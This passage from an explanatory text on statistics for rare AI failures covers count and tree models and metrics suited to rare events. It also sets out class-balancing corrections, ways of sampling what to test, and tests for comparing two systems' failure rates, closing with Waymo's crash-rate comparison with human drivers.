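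*Predicting Drought and Subsidence Risks in France* (Charpentier, James and Ali, 2021) applies this kind of model to insurance claims on houses damaged when clay soil shrinks in a drought. Each observation was one town in one year, and the exposure was the number of insurance contracts there. In the Poisson regression on data up to 2018, the coefficient for towns that had previously requested official disaster recognition was 3.902, which means they had about 50 times the claim rate of other towns with the same soil and weather.

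The reported standard error of 0.038 implies an interval of 46 to 53, which is much too narrow because the claims are overdispersed. The team compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. The AIC is minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. It was 114,189 for the Poisson model, 100,491 for the negative binomial and 54,375 for the zero-inflated negative binomial.

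The differences were much smaller for bugs in Equinox, a Java framework. In *Software defect prediction with zero-inflated Poisson models*, Rodriguez, Dolado and colleagues (2019) predicted the number of bugs in each module from measures of its code, such as the number of methods. The AIC was 632 for the Poisson model, 629 for the negative binomial and 607 for the zero-inflated Poisson. Adding overdispersion to the zero-inflated model didn't improve it. This is a single data set, and the scores measure fit to the data used to fit the models, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the models would predict bugs in new code.

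### Trees, forests and neural networks

Count regression assumes that a factor multiplies the failure rate by the same amount everywhere, unless the analyst adds an interaction. If medical prompts failed only when they were also very long, the analyst would have to think of that combination. A regression tree can find it by repeatedly splitting the prompts into groups. With a Poisson loss, it chooses the split that most reduces the Poisson deviance,

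2 Σ [*y*ᵢ ln(*y*ᵢ/μᵢ) − (*y*ᵢ − μᵢ)],

where the logarithmic term is zero if *y*ᵢ is zero. Each final group, or leaf, gets a predicted rate equal to its failures divided by its exposure.

A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different resample of the data. Boosting adds small trees one after another, so that

log μᵢ = log *E*ᵢ + Σ_h *g*_h(*x*ᵢ),

where *g*_h is the contribution of tree *h*. Under a Poisson loss, each new tree is fitted to the remaining errors *y*ᵢ − μᵢ. A neural network replaces the sum of trees with layers of adjustable weights. When each observation is a single output, any of these learners can use the logistic loss, which is −ln *p* for a failure and −ln(1 − *p*) for a benign output. The two losses are almost the same for small *p*, because −ln(1 − *p*) is then close to *p*.

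Charpentier and colleagues compared their regressions with two random forests, predicting each year's claims from earlier years only. One forest used squared error, and the other used the Poisson loss with an exposure offset. The Poisson forest and the zero-inflated negative binomial came closest to the real yearly totals, and the squared-error forest predicted too many claims in 2018. The two closest models both put too many of that year's claims near the coasts and too few in central France, though the Poisson forest's shortfall in central France was smaller. The researchers judged the forests by graphs and maps, which are too imprecise to rank two models this close, and they doubted that such a small gain justified a model so much harder to interpret.

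The two kinds of model also behave differently outside the range of the data, and neither is very reliable there. A tree predicts the same rate for the most extreme drought on record and for one twice as bad. The Poisson regression multiplies the claim rate by 5.3 for each further unit on the soil-temperature index, however high the index goes.

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) are flexible and give a full account of uncertainty. The model is a sum of many small trees, with a prior that keeps each tree's contribution small. *Log-Linear Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Categorical and Count Responses* (Murray, 2017) extends BART to Poisson and negative binomial counts, with an exposure offset and optional extra zeros. On citation counts for European patents, the zero-inflated negative binomial version scored better on an information criterion than three more-conventional models,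 including one whose terms earlier researchers had selected for those data.

The patents averaged 1.6 citations each, and Murray's prior for that example put about 95% of its weight on means between 0.02 and 50. An evaluator would have to recentre the prior for rare failures. If it were centred on A's rate of 0.0006 with the same spread, about 95% of its weight would fall between roughly 0.00001 and 0.03. Prompt 1's observed rate of 0.125 is above that range.

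### Scores that look good when failures are rare

A predictor that labels every output benign classifies 99.94% of A's outputs correctly but finds none of the failures. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is therefore nearly useless here. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a 1% event rate.

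The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign output. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it compares one failure with one benign output at a time, it does not depend on how many benign outputs there are. Suppose a predictor flags 90% of failures and 10% of benign outputs. Its AUC is about 0.965 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. In a million of A's outputs, it would flag 540 of the 600 failures and 99,940 benign outputs, so only 0.54% of its flags would be correct.

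Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the predictor flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarizes both over all thresholds. Random ranking gives a PR-AUC equal to the event rate, so readers need that rate to interpret the score. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a model of undiagnosed diabetes with an AUC of 0.83 but a PR-AUC of only 0.13, where the event rate is about 0.04. The same study's model for sepsis patients has an AUC of 0.70 but a PR-AUC of 0.97. The PR-AUC is apparently so high because the model treats survival as the event, and 92.6% of the patients survived.

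The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It is also hard to interpret when events are rare. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in simulations with 2% events, predicting zero for everyone scored 0.02, the same to two decimals as the best models. The average logistic loss, or log loss, is more useful because it becomes infinite if a predictor assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A constant prediction of 0.0006 has a log loss of about 0.00505 on A's data. An evaluator can report how much lower a learner's log loss is than that of the constant prediction on prompts the learner has not seen.

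Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, needs separate checks. The calibration intercept is the *a* in

logit P(failure) = *a* + logit p̂,

where p̂ is the predicted probability, and a negative *a* means that the predictions are too high on average. A calibration slope, the coefficient of logit p̂ when it is free to vary, is below one if the predictions are too extreme. These checks also need failures. Even if the outputs were independent, twelve failures could not distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from one whose predicted total was 40% too low.

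When the predictions will guide a decision, net benefit takes the costs into account:

net benefit = [TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)]/*N*,

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags among *N* outputs, and *t* is the probability above which a reviewer would want to see an output. If *t* is 0.001, catching one failure is worth 999 false alarms, and the predictor with 540 correct flags has a positive net benefit of 0.00044. If *t* is 0.01, its net benefit is negative, and the reviewer would do better to ignore it.

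### How many failures a learner needs

The number of failures limits a predictive model much more than the number of outputs does. *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health*, a systematic review, cites a rule of thumb of at least ten events per candidate predictor and notes that machine learning often needs more than 200. At A's failure rate, a regression with five predictors would need about 83,000 outputs to reach 50 failures. A flexible learner that needed 200 failures for each of the same predictors would need 1,000 failures, or about 1.7 million outputs. The review calls such rules a simplification, and for A they understate the number of failures needed because its failures cluster.

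Overfitting is easy with text. If an embedding represents each prompt by 1,000 numbers, a linear classifier can almost always separate A's six failing prompts from the other 494 without error, as it could for six prompts picked at random.

The evaluator therefore has to test the learner on new prompts, keeping all 40 outputs to a prompt on the same side of the split. A predictor that had memorized A's six failing prompts would have an AUC of 0.994 on those 20,000 outputs, but it could not predict failures on any other prompt. Even a proper split doesn't help much with so few failures. If the evaluator sets aside 100 of A's 500 prompts, there is a 26% chance that they include none of the six failing ones.

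Clinical research has compared flexible learners with regression on events far more common than A's failures. *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model* (2026) included 55 patients whose wounds healed poorly after surgery. Boosting had a higher AUC than logistic regression on the training data (0.925 against 0.864), but logistic regression was the most stable in validation. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression and from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning, but the models came from different studies and were not tested on the same data. *Development and validation of a predictive model for COPD* justifies using logistic regression by citing a systematic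 review that found no performance benefit from machine learning in clinical prediction.

The clinical studies mostly use a modest number of measurements that doctors already believe to be relevant. Prompts are less structured, and a flexible learner that can process their text may find patterns that no list of factors includes. But the clinical results give little reason to expect such a learner to succeed with only a dozen failures, so there is reason to collect more before using one.

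| | Count regression | Forests and boosted trees | Neural predictor | Count BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures needed | Roughly ten or more per predictor | Often hundreds per predictor | Often more, unless it builds on a trained model | Many, though the prior limits overfitting |
| Calibration | Good on average, poor if the assumed form is wrong | Needs a check on new prompts | Needs a check, often overconfident | Depends on the prior and count model |
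| Uncertainty | Standard errors that allow for clustering | Bootstrap over prompts | Bootstrap or repeated training | Posterior interval for each prediction |
| Outside the tested range | Continues the trend | Stays flat | Hard to foresee | Stays flat |
| Interpretability | Rate ratios | Importance scores and plots | Importance scores, often for unnamed features | Plots with intervals |

### Training on equal numbers of failures and successes

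When failures are rare, a learner can achieve a low loss by predicting almost zero for every case. Many researchers respond by balancing the training data. Random undersampling discards benign cases until the two classes are the same size, random oversampling duplicates failures, and SMOTE creates synthetic failures that lie between existing ones.

Balancing changes what the predicted probabilities mean. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of failure for a given input are the overall odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such inputs are among failures than among benign cases. Balanced data set the overall odds to one, so the learner's predicted odds are the likelihood ratio alone. To recover the real probability *p* from a prediction *q*, the analyst multiplies by the true odds, where τ is the true failure rate:

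*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [τ/(1 − τ)].

A prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9. With A's rate of 0.0006, the true odds are 9 × 0.0006/0.9994 ≈ 0.0054, so the true failure probability is about 0.5%. A prediction of 0.99 corresponds to 5.6%, and a prediction of 0.999 corresponds to 37%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this distortion in logistic regression on simulated data. With 1% events, balancing gave median calibration intercepts of −4.5 or lower, in line with the −4.6 the formula gives. For A's rate, the formula gives −7.4. Balancing did not systematically improve the AUC. It made the models flag more of the true events at a threshold of 0.5, but so did lowering the threshold on a model trained on the original data.

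Carriero and colleagues extended the test to six algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees, with 2,000 simulated data sets in each of 18 scenarios. Balancing nearly always made the predicted risks too high. When 2% of cases were events, it improved ranking for random forests and support vector machines but worsened it for boosted trees. Correcting the intercept afterwards fixed the average risk but not the slope. Models trained on the original data were usually better, but at the 2% event rate their calibration also varied widely between data sets. The main scenario had only about 36 events to learn from.

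Andersen and colleagues found similar results with real patients when they trained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 people. Balancing raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, and did not generally improve AUC. In the one clear exception, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. That forest was badly calibrated even on the original data, with a calibration slope of 0.11, so avoiding balancing does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

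An analyst who has already balanced the data can correct the model's predictions instead of starting again. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, by Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, proposes a correction that left ranking performance unchanged and generally improved calibration. The odds formula suits random under- and oversampling because they leave the mix of cases within each class unchanged on average. It is less reliable after SMOTE, which creates synthetic failures that may not resemble real ones.

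None of these studies tested event rates below 1%, which is about 17 times A's rate. But the algebra holds for any event rate, so the distortion of probabilities also applies to AI failures and is larger there. The results on ranking are less certain to apply.

### Corrections for rare events in logistic regression

Deliberately keeping fewer benign cases can still save money. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) studied events such as wars, which can be thousands of times rarer than non-events. According to the online notes *Rare Events*, their approach is to collect data on every conflict but only on a random selection of peaceful years. When events are scarce, additional non-events add little information. For A, an evaluator could pay experts to annotate all 12 failures but only a random 120 of the 19,988 benign outputs. If the annotated factor had little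 effect and the outputs were independent, the variance of its coefficient would rise by only about 10%.

The researcher then has to undo the selection. Prior correction leaves the other coefficients alone and subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept, where ȳ is the share of failures in the selected data. For a balanced sample from A, this is 7.4, the same shift as before. The alternative is to weight failures by τ/ȳ and benign cases by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). Both need a value for τ from outside the selected sample, which in A's case comes from the original random test.

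Even without any selection, logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, as King and Zeng warn. In a model with no predictors, the estimated log-odds are too low by about 1/(2*k*) on average after *k* failures. For A, this is 0.04, which is negligible. The bias can become serious when there are several predictors and few failures.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* also points to a method by Firth (1993), which corrects the bias during the fitting. Instead of the log-likelihood ln *L*, the computer maximizes

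ln *L*(β) + ½ ln |*I*(β)|,

where *I*(β) is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The extra term is equivalent to Jeffreys's prior. With no predictors, the estimate becomes (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), or 0.000625 for A and 0.000025 for C. Firth's method also handles separation, as when none of the French prompts in a test fail. Ordinary logistic regression then pushes the coefficient for French towards minus infinity, while Firth's version keeps it finite.

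Paul Allison, writing for Statistical Horizons, suggests that a case could be made for always using the penalized version. One argument against this is that it makes predicted probabilities too high when failures are rare. The predicted total exceeds the observed total by about half a failure per coefficient, so a model of A with six coefficients would predict about 15 failures instead of the 12 observed. The analyst can avoid this by refitting the intercept afterwards.

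### Predicting the failures of AI models

The comparisons above come from medicine, insurance, patents and conventional software. Recent work predicts the failures of AI models, but mostly where failures are common.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) predicts a language model's errors from the input alone, using the probability the model assigns to each part of the prompt. These measurements predicted errors on idioms and other figurative language better than standard baselines did on all five data sets. The useful signal came from particular phrases for larger models and was spread over the whole input for smaller ones.

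Other predictors use the model's internal state. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gave language models corrupted prompts and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this state as input, to predict which prompts the model would get wrong. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures, and 57.6% to 76.6% of the flagged inputs were failures. These figures imply a failure rate of at least 17% in every setting. If flagging 10% of inputs on A also caught a third of the failures, matching the best of these results, only about one flag in 500 would be right.

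Some methods exclude rare failures by design. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) predicted reasoning errors from the probabilities models assigned to their own words. Its predictions about two kinds of failure held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and task. The analysis excluded combinations with extreme failure rates because their PR-AUC was unreliable.

Failure predictors for robots are limited by the same shortage of failures, and they also do poorly on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a probe that predicts failures in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It used 158 to 209 labeled episodes for calibration, including 92 to 120 failures. At A's rate, collecting 92 failures would take about 150,000 outputs. On a real robot, two versions of the probe identified the type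 of failure 54% and 57% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 22% and 16% of the time on unfamiliar ones, where random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

This work shows that prompts and internal states contain information about upcoming failures. It does not show how much of that information remains when only one output in 1,700 fails, or when the prompts differ from those the predictor was trained on.

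### Explaining a learned predictor

An analyst can read a rate ratio directly from a count regression, but needs further analysis to see how a factor affects the predictions of a forest or neural network. One common method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one factor across prompts and measures how much worse the predictions become. Another, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes as the analyst varies one factor and leaves the rest unchanged.

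Such explanations are unstable when there are few failures. Charpentier and colleagues note that trees grown on different subsets of the same data often split on different variables. A learner trained on A would have only six failing prompts, and removing prompt 1 could completely change the order of importance. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts would reveal this instability.

Even a stable explanation only shows what the predictor relies on, which may not be what causes the failures. If medical content causes failures and medical prompts tend to be long, a learner may rely on length, but shortening the prompts would not prevent the failures. Finding the cause requires an experiment, such as running the same requests in long and short versions.

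### Letting a learner choose what to test

Even a predictor with many false alarms can reduce the amount of testing needed, as long as the evaluator knows each case's probability of being chosen. Suppose A would fail on 600 of a million prompts from the reference distribution if it answered each once. The predictor with 90% recall puts about 100,000 of these prompts in a high-risk group, including 540 of the 600 that A would fail on. The other 900,000 prompts contain the remaining 60 failures.

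The evaluator can afford 20,000 outputs and tests 10,000 random prompts from each group. Every high-risk prompt then has a probability of 1/10 of being tested, and every other prompt 1/90. The overall rate is estimated by

(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the tested prompts, *N* is a million, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of testing prompt *i*. A failure in the high-risk group counts as 10 and a failure in the other group as 90. The estimate is unbiased because each prompt enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes *y*ᵢ/πᵢ, which averages out to *y*ᵢ however good or bad the predictor is. The only condition is that every prompt that could fail has some chance of selection.

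If the test found 54 failures in the high-risk group and one in the other, the estimate would be (540 + 90)/1,000,000 = 0.00063. Dividing the 55 failures by the 20,000 prompts tested would give 0.00275, more than four times too high. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.00010, compared with 0.00017 for 20,000 prompts chosen at random. A random sample would need about 55,000 prompts to match the weighted estimate's standard error. If the predictor were no better than chance, the weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to 0.00022.

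Most of the remaining danger lies in the group that the predictor classifies as safe. That group's 10,000 outputs have about a 50% chance of containing no failures, in which case the usual formula would give a failure rate of exactly zero. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.0003, which would add 0.00027 to the overall rate.

The evaluator can also test in batches and retrain the learner after each one, as long as it fixes the selection probabilities for a batch before seeing that batch's results. The retraining, too, should weight each case by 1/πᵢ. Otherwise the learner will fit the failure rate among the selected cases instead of the real one, and its predicted probabilities will be too high, just as they are after balancing.

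## Comparing the failure rates of two systems

System A failed 12 times in 20,000 outputs and System B failed 4 times. The difference may be due to luck, because two systems with the same failure rate would sometimes differ this much. How often this happens depends on how the failures cluster. Since both systems answered the same prompts, an evaluator can judge this better by comparing their results prompt by prompt.

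### Differences and ratios

The rate difference is *p*_A − *p*_B, or 0.0006 − 0.0002 = 0.0004 for the invented systems. The rate ratio is *p*_A/*p*_B, or 0.0006/0.0002 = 3.

An operator choosing between systems A and B needs the difference between their failure rates to work out how many failures a switch would prevent. If A fails 600 times per million outputs and B fails 200 times, switching from A to B at a million outputs a day would prevent about 400 failures daily, and the operator can weigh those against B's price or speed. If A failed three times per billion outputs and B once, the ratio of their rates would still be 3, but the switch would prevent about one failure every 500 days.

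The ratio of the two failure rates is more useful than their difference for judging whether a safeguard works. If a filter stops two thirds of failures on both easy and hard traffic, the ratio is 1/3 on both, but the difference depends on how common failures were without the filter.

Exposure per failure is a poor basis for either comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, quotes an example from a checklist for studies of automated vehicles. One driving system averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

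### An exact test for two counts

Suppose A and B had the same failure rate. They produced equal numbers of outputs, so each of the 16 failures would be equally likely to come from either system, like a fair coin toss. The probability that A gets 12 or more of them is

[C(16, 12) + C(16, 13) + C(16, 14) + C(16, 15) + C(16, 16)]/2^16 = 2,517/65,536 ≈ 0.038.

B could just as easily have been the one with more failures by chance, so we use the two-sided p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction. It is about 0.077. Statisticians call this a conditional test because it takes the total of 16 failures as given.

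The same reasoning gives an interval for the rate ratio *r*. With exposures *E*_A and *E*_B, the expected share of failures that come from A is

*s* = *rE*_A/(*rE*_A + *E*_B).

With equal exposures, the ratio of A's failure rate to B's is *r* = *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is A's share of all the failures. If A had 12 of the 16 failures, the exact 95% interval for *s* is 0.476 to 0.927, so the interval for *r* is about 0.9 to 12.8. A could fail slightly less often than B or more than twelve times as often.

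Other methods give p-values below the conventional 5% threshold. The bell-curve approximation puts the difference at 0.0004 ± 0.00039, which gives a p-value of 0.046. The mid-p method, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.049. The exact test is the most cautious because counts are whole numbers. With 16 failures, only a split of 13 to 3 or more uneven falls below 5%, and chance alone produces such a split 2.1% of the time. If a decision depends on which of these methods the evaluator picked, it needs more data.

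All three methods also assume that failures are independent. A's failures cluster, so treating the 16 failures as separate coin tosses overstates the evidence.

### Comparing the systems prompt by prompt

A sign-flip test accounts for this clustering by treating each prompt as one unit. The evaluator subtracts B's failures from A's on every prompt. The differences are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 on prompts 1 to 7 and zero on the other 493, and they sum to 8.

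If the two systems behaved identically, swapping their labels on any prompt would give an equally likely result. A swap reverses the sign of that prompt's difference, so all 2^7 = 128 combinations of signs for the seven nonzero differences would be equally likely. Six combinations give a total of 8 or more: all seven positive, or all positive except one of the five differences of size 1. Another six give −8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 12/128, or about 0.094.

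The two tests' p-values differ far more for A and C. C had no failures, so the split is 12 to 0 and the conditional test gives a p-value of 0.0005. The sign-flip test gives 2/64, or 0.031, because only six prompts produced failures.

Only prompts on which the systems differ affect the sign-flip test's p-value, because flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 5,000 would leave the p-value at 0.094 if neither system failed on the added prompts, although the rate difference would be ten times smaller. If the systems differ on only five prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the 5% level even if all five favor the same system.

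Using the same prompts for both systems reduces the standard error if both tend to fail on the same ones. The variance of the difference is

Var(p̂_A − p̂_B) = Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B).

A's and B's failure counts have a correlation of 0.86 across the 500 prompts. The standard error of the difference is therefore 0.00021, compared with 0.00033 if each system had answered its own random set of 500 prompts with the same spread of failures. Without pairing, each system would have needed about 1,200 prompts for the same precision. Almost all of this gain comes from prompts 1 and 2, on which both systems failed, so an evaluator cannot count on it in the next test.

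Pairing can matter even more when each prompt gets a single output. Suppose A fails on 12 of 20,000 prompts and B fails on 4. If A also fails on B's four, the systems differ on eight prompts, and A is the one that fails on all eight, so the p-value is 2/2^8, or 0.008. If no prompt makes both systems fail, the split is 12 to 4 again and the p-value is 0.077, so pairing doesn't help.

### How large a test needs to be

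Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. An evaluator who uses the bell-curve approximation declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To do so 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With *n* outputs per system, the squared standard error is about (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*, so

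*n* ≈ 2.80² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Telling a rate of 0.0006 from one of 0.0003 therefore takes about 7.85 × 0.0009/0.0003², or 78,000, independent outputs per system. The evaluator would expect about 47 failures from one system and 24 from the other. With A's design effect of 3.15, each system would need about 247,000 outputs, or 6,200 prompts with 40 outputs each. If pairing reduced the variance as much as it did for A and B, about 101,000 outputs would be enough.

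The required sample size depends strongly on how far apart the rates are. Detecting a 10% increase from 0.0003 would take about 5.5 million independent outputs per system. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly notes that comparing two crash rates takes fewer miles when the gap between them is larger and when the kind of crash is more common.

With 20,000 outputs per system, the invented test is too small to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006. The probability of detecting it is about 29% if outputs are independent, and about 12% with A's design effect.

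### Regression when exposures differ

Systems often answer different numbers of prompts, or prompts on different topics. A negative binomial regression can adjust for both. It uses the same equation as the Poisson regression in the previous section, including the offset for exposure, but allows for overdispersion. If a predictor is 1 for A and 0 for B, its coefficient is the logarithm of the rate ratio. If B had received fewer medical prompts than A, a term for topic would adjust the ratio for that difference.

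For A and B, the estimated ratio is again 3. With A's dispersion used for both systems, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 15. It is wider than the exact interval because the model allows failures to cluster, and wider than necessary because this version of the model treats A's and B's counts on the same prompt as unrelated. A random effect for each prompt, shared by both systems, would account for the pairing, but seven failing prompts provide very little data for estimating it.

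### Evidence that two systems are equally safe

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two systems are equally safe. Suppose two systems each failed 12 times in 20,000 independent outputs. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their failure rates runs from 0.41 to 2.43, so either system's true failure rate could be more than twice the other's.

An evaluator who wants to claim that a new system is no worse than the old one needs a non-inferiority test. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable ratio of the new system's failure rate to the old one's. The new system passes if the upper limit of the confidence interval for this ratio is below the margin. A small test gives a wide interval and usually fails to prove the claim, so the evaluator has no incentive to test too little.

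The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming that both systems have a true failure rate of 0.0006 and that outputs are independent.

| Margin for the rate ratio | Expected failures per system | Outputs per system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 43,000 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 125,000 |
| 1.25 | 248 | 414,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,361 | 2.3 million |

If outputs were independent, B could replace A under a margin of 1.25, because the 95% upper limit for B's failure rate would be 1.10 times A's. This holds even though the exact test did not show that B is better. With the negative binomial interval, which allows for clustering, the limit is 1.7 times A's, which exceeds the margin.

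A margin can also be a difference, such as one extra failure in 10,000 outputs. This makes sense if the operator cares about the number of people harmed, but it is very lenient when failures are rare. A system whose failure rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001 would stay within this margin despite failing ten times as often. A ratio margin can also hide a gradual decline if each release is compared only with the one before. If each of five releases failed 25% more often than the previous one, the last would fail about three times as often as the original. Comparing every release with the same reference prevents this.

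### Many categories and repeated looks

An evaluator who compares two systems on many kinds of failure will find differences that aren't there. Williams and colleagues, for example, track 20 categories of misbehavior. If a new model were identical to the old one in all 20, independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value in each category must be 0.0025 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it reduces power. The sample size needed to distinguish a failure rate of 0.0006 from one of 0.0003 nearly doubles, to about 149,000 independent outputs. If a category has 16 failures, at least 15 must come from one system to reach the threshold. If it has fewer than ten, no split can reach it.

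The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *i* is its position, and flags every category up to that point. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of flagged categories are false alarms on average. This seems the better first screen for safety testing, because a missed increase is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up. The evaluator can then rerun the flagged categories on fresh prompts.

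Testing repeatedly as data accumulate also raises the false positive rate. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will report a difference between identical systems about 14% of the time. With ten batches the figure is 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%. For five planned checks, Pocock's rule keeps the overall rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each. The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires an extremely small p-value at the first check but only about 0.041 at the last, so it loses little power if the test runs to the end.

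These rules fix the number of looks in advance. A likelihood ratio allows a look after every failure. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether A fails three times as often as B. Each failure would then come from A with probability 3/4, instead of 1/2 if the rates are equal. After *a* failures from A and *b* from B, the likelihood ratio is

(3/4 ÷ 1/2)^*a* × (1/4 ÷ 1/2)^*b* = 1.5^*a* × 0.5^*b*.

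If the systems are equally safe, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks it. With 12 failures against 4, the ratio is 8.1, so the test should continue. To allow for clustering, the evaluator can count each prompt once, for whichever system failed more on it. That gives six prompts against one and a ratio of 5.7.

### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers

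Most of these problems arise in Waymo's published comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers. The event is a crash of a given severity, and the exposure is miles driven with no human at the wheel. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

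| Outcome | Waymo crashes (per million miles) | Expected for human drivers (per million miles) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.01) | 58 (0.21) | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 (0.29) | 437 (1.61) | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 (0.67) | 1,024 (3.77) | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as known. This simplification makes little difference because the human rate comes from billions of miles. The variance of a log rate ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the two crash counts. In an earlier comparison, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, while its benchmark had about 29,000 in 17.8 billion miles, so the benchmark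 contributed only about 0.1% of the variance.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. The most recent, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The latest figure, based on 38 times as many miles, is almost the same at 82%.

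Waymo tests each crash type separately. On its page, it compares airbag and injury crashes by type in 16 tests and marks 14 of the results as significant. By a rough calculation, a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests would leave 13 of them significant. The exception is airbag crashes in a miscellaneous group, where Waymo had 2 against an expected 9. The other reductions are too large for multiple testing to explain. For example, Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404.

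A crash type can become a larger share of all crashes even while its rate falls. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. But these crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of those expected of human drivers, because other types fell further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares these shares, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage, but it acknowledges that shares do not measure rates.

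### Choosing the human benchmark

Human crash rates vary so much by location that the choice of benchmark can change the result. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but 66% below Phoenix's. Waymo builds its benchmarks from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

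The two rates must also use the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so the appropriate human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo look worse than it is.

Crashes are underreported more often for human drivers than for Waymo. Waymo cites federal estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while a federal order requires the company to report its own. In 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for the missing 32%. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company makes no such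 adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It acknowledges that it cannot easily quantify the uncertainty in the 32% and that a national estimate may not fit its cities, so the true uncertainty about injury crashes is larger than the table shows.

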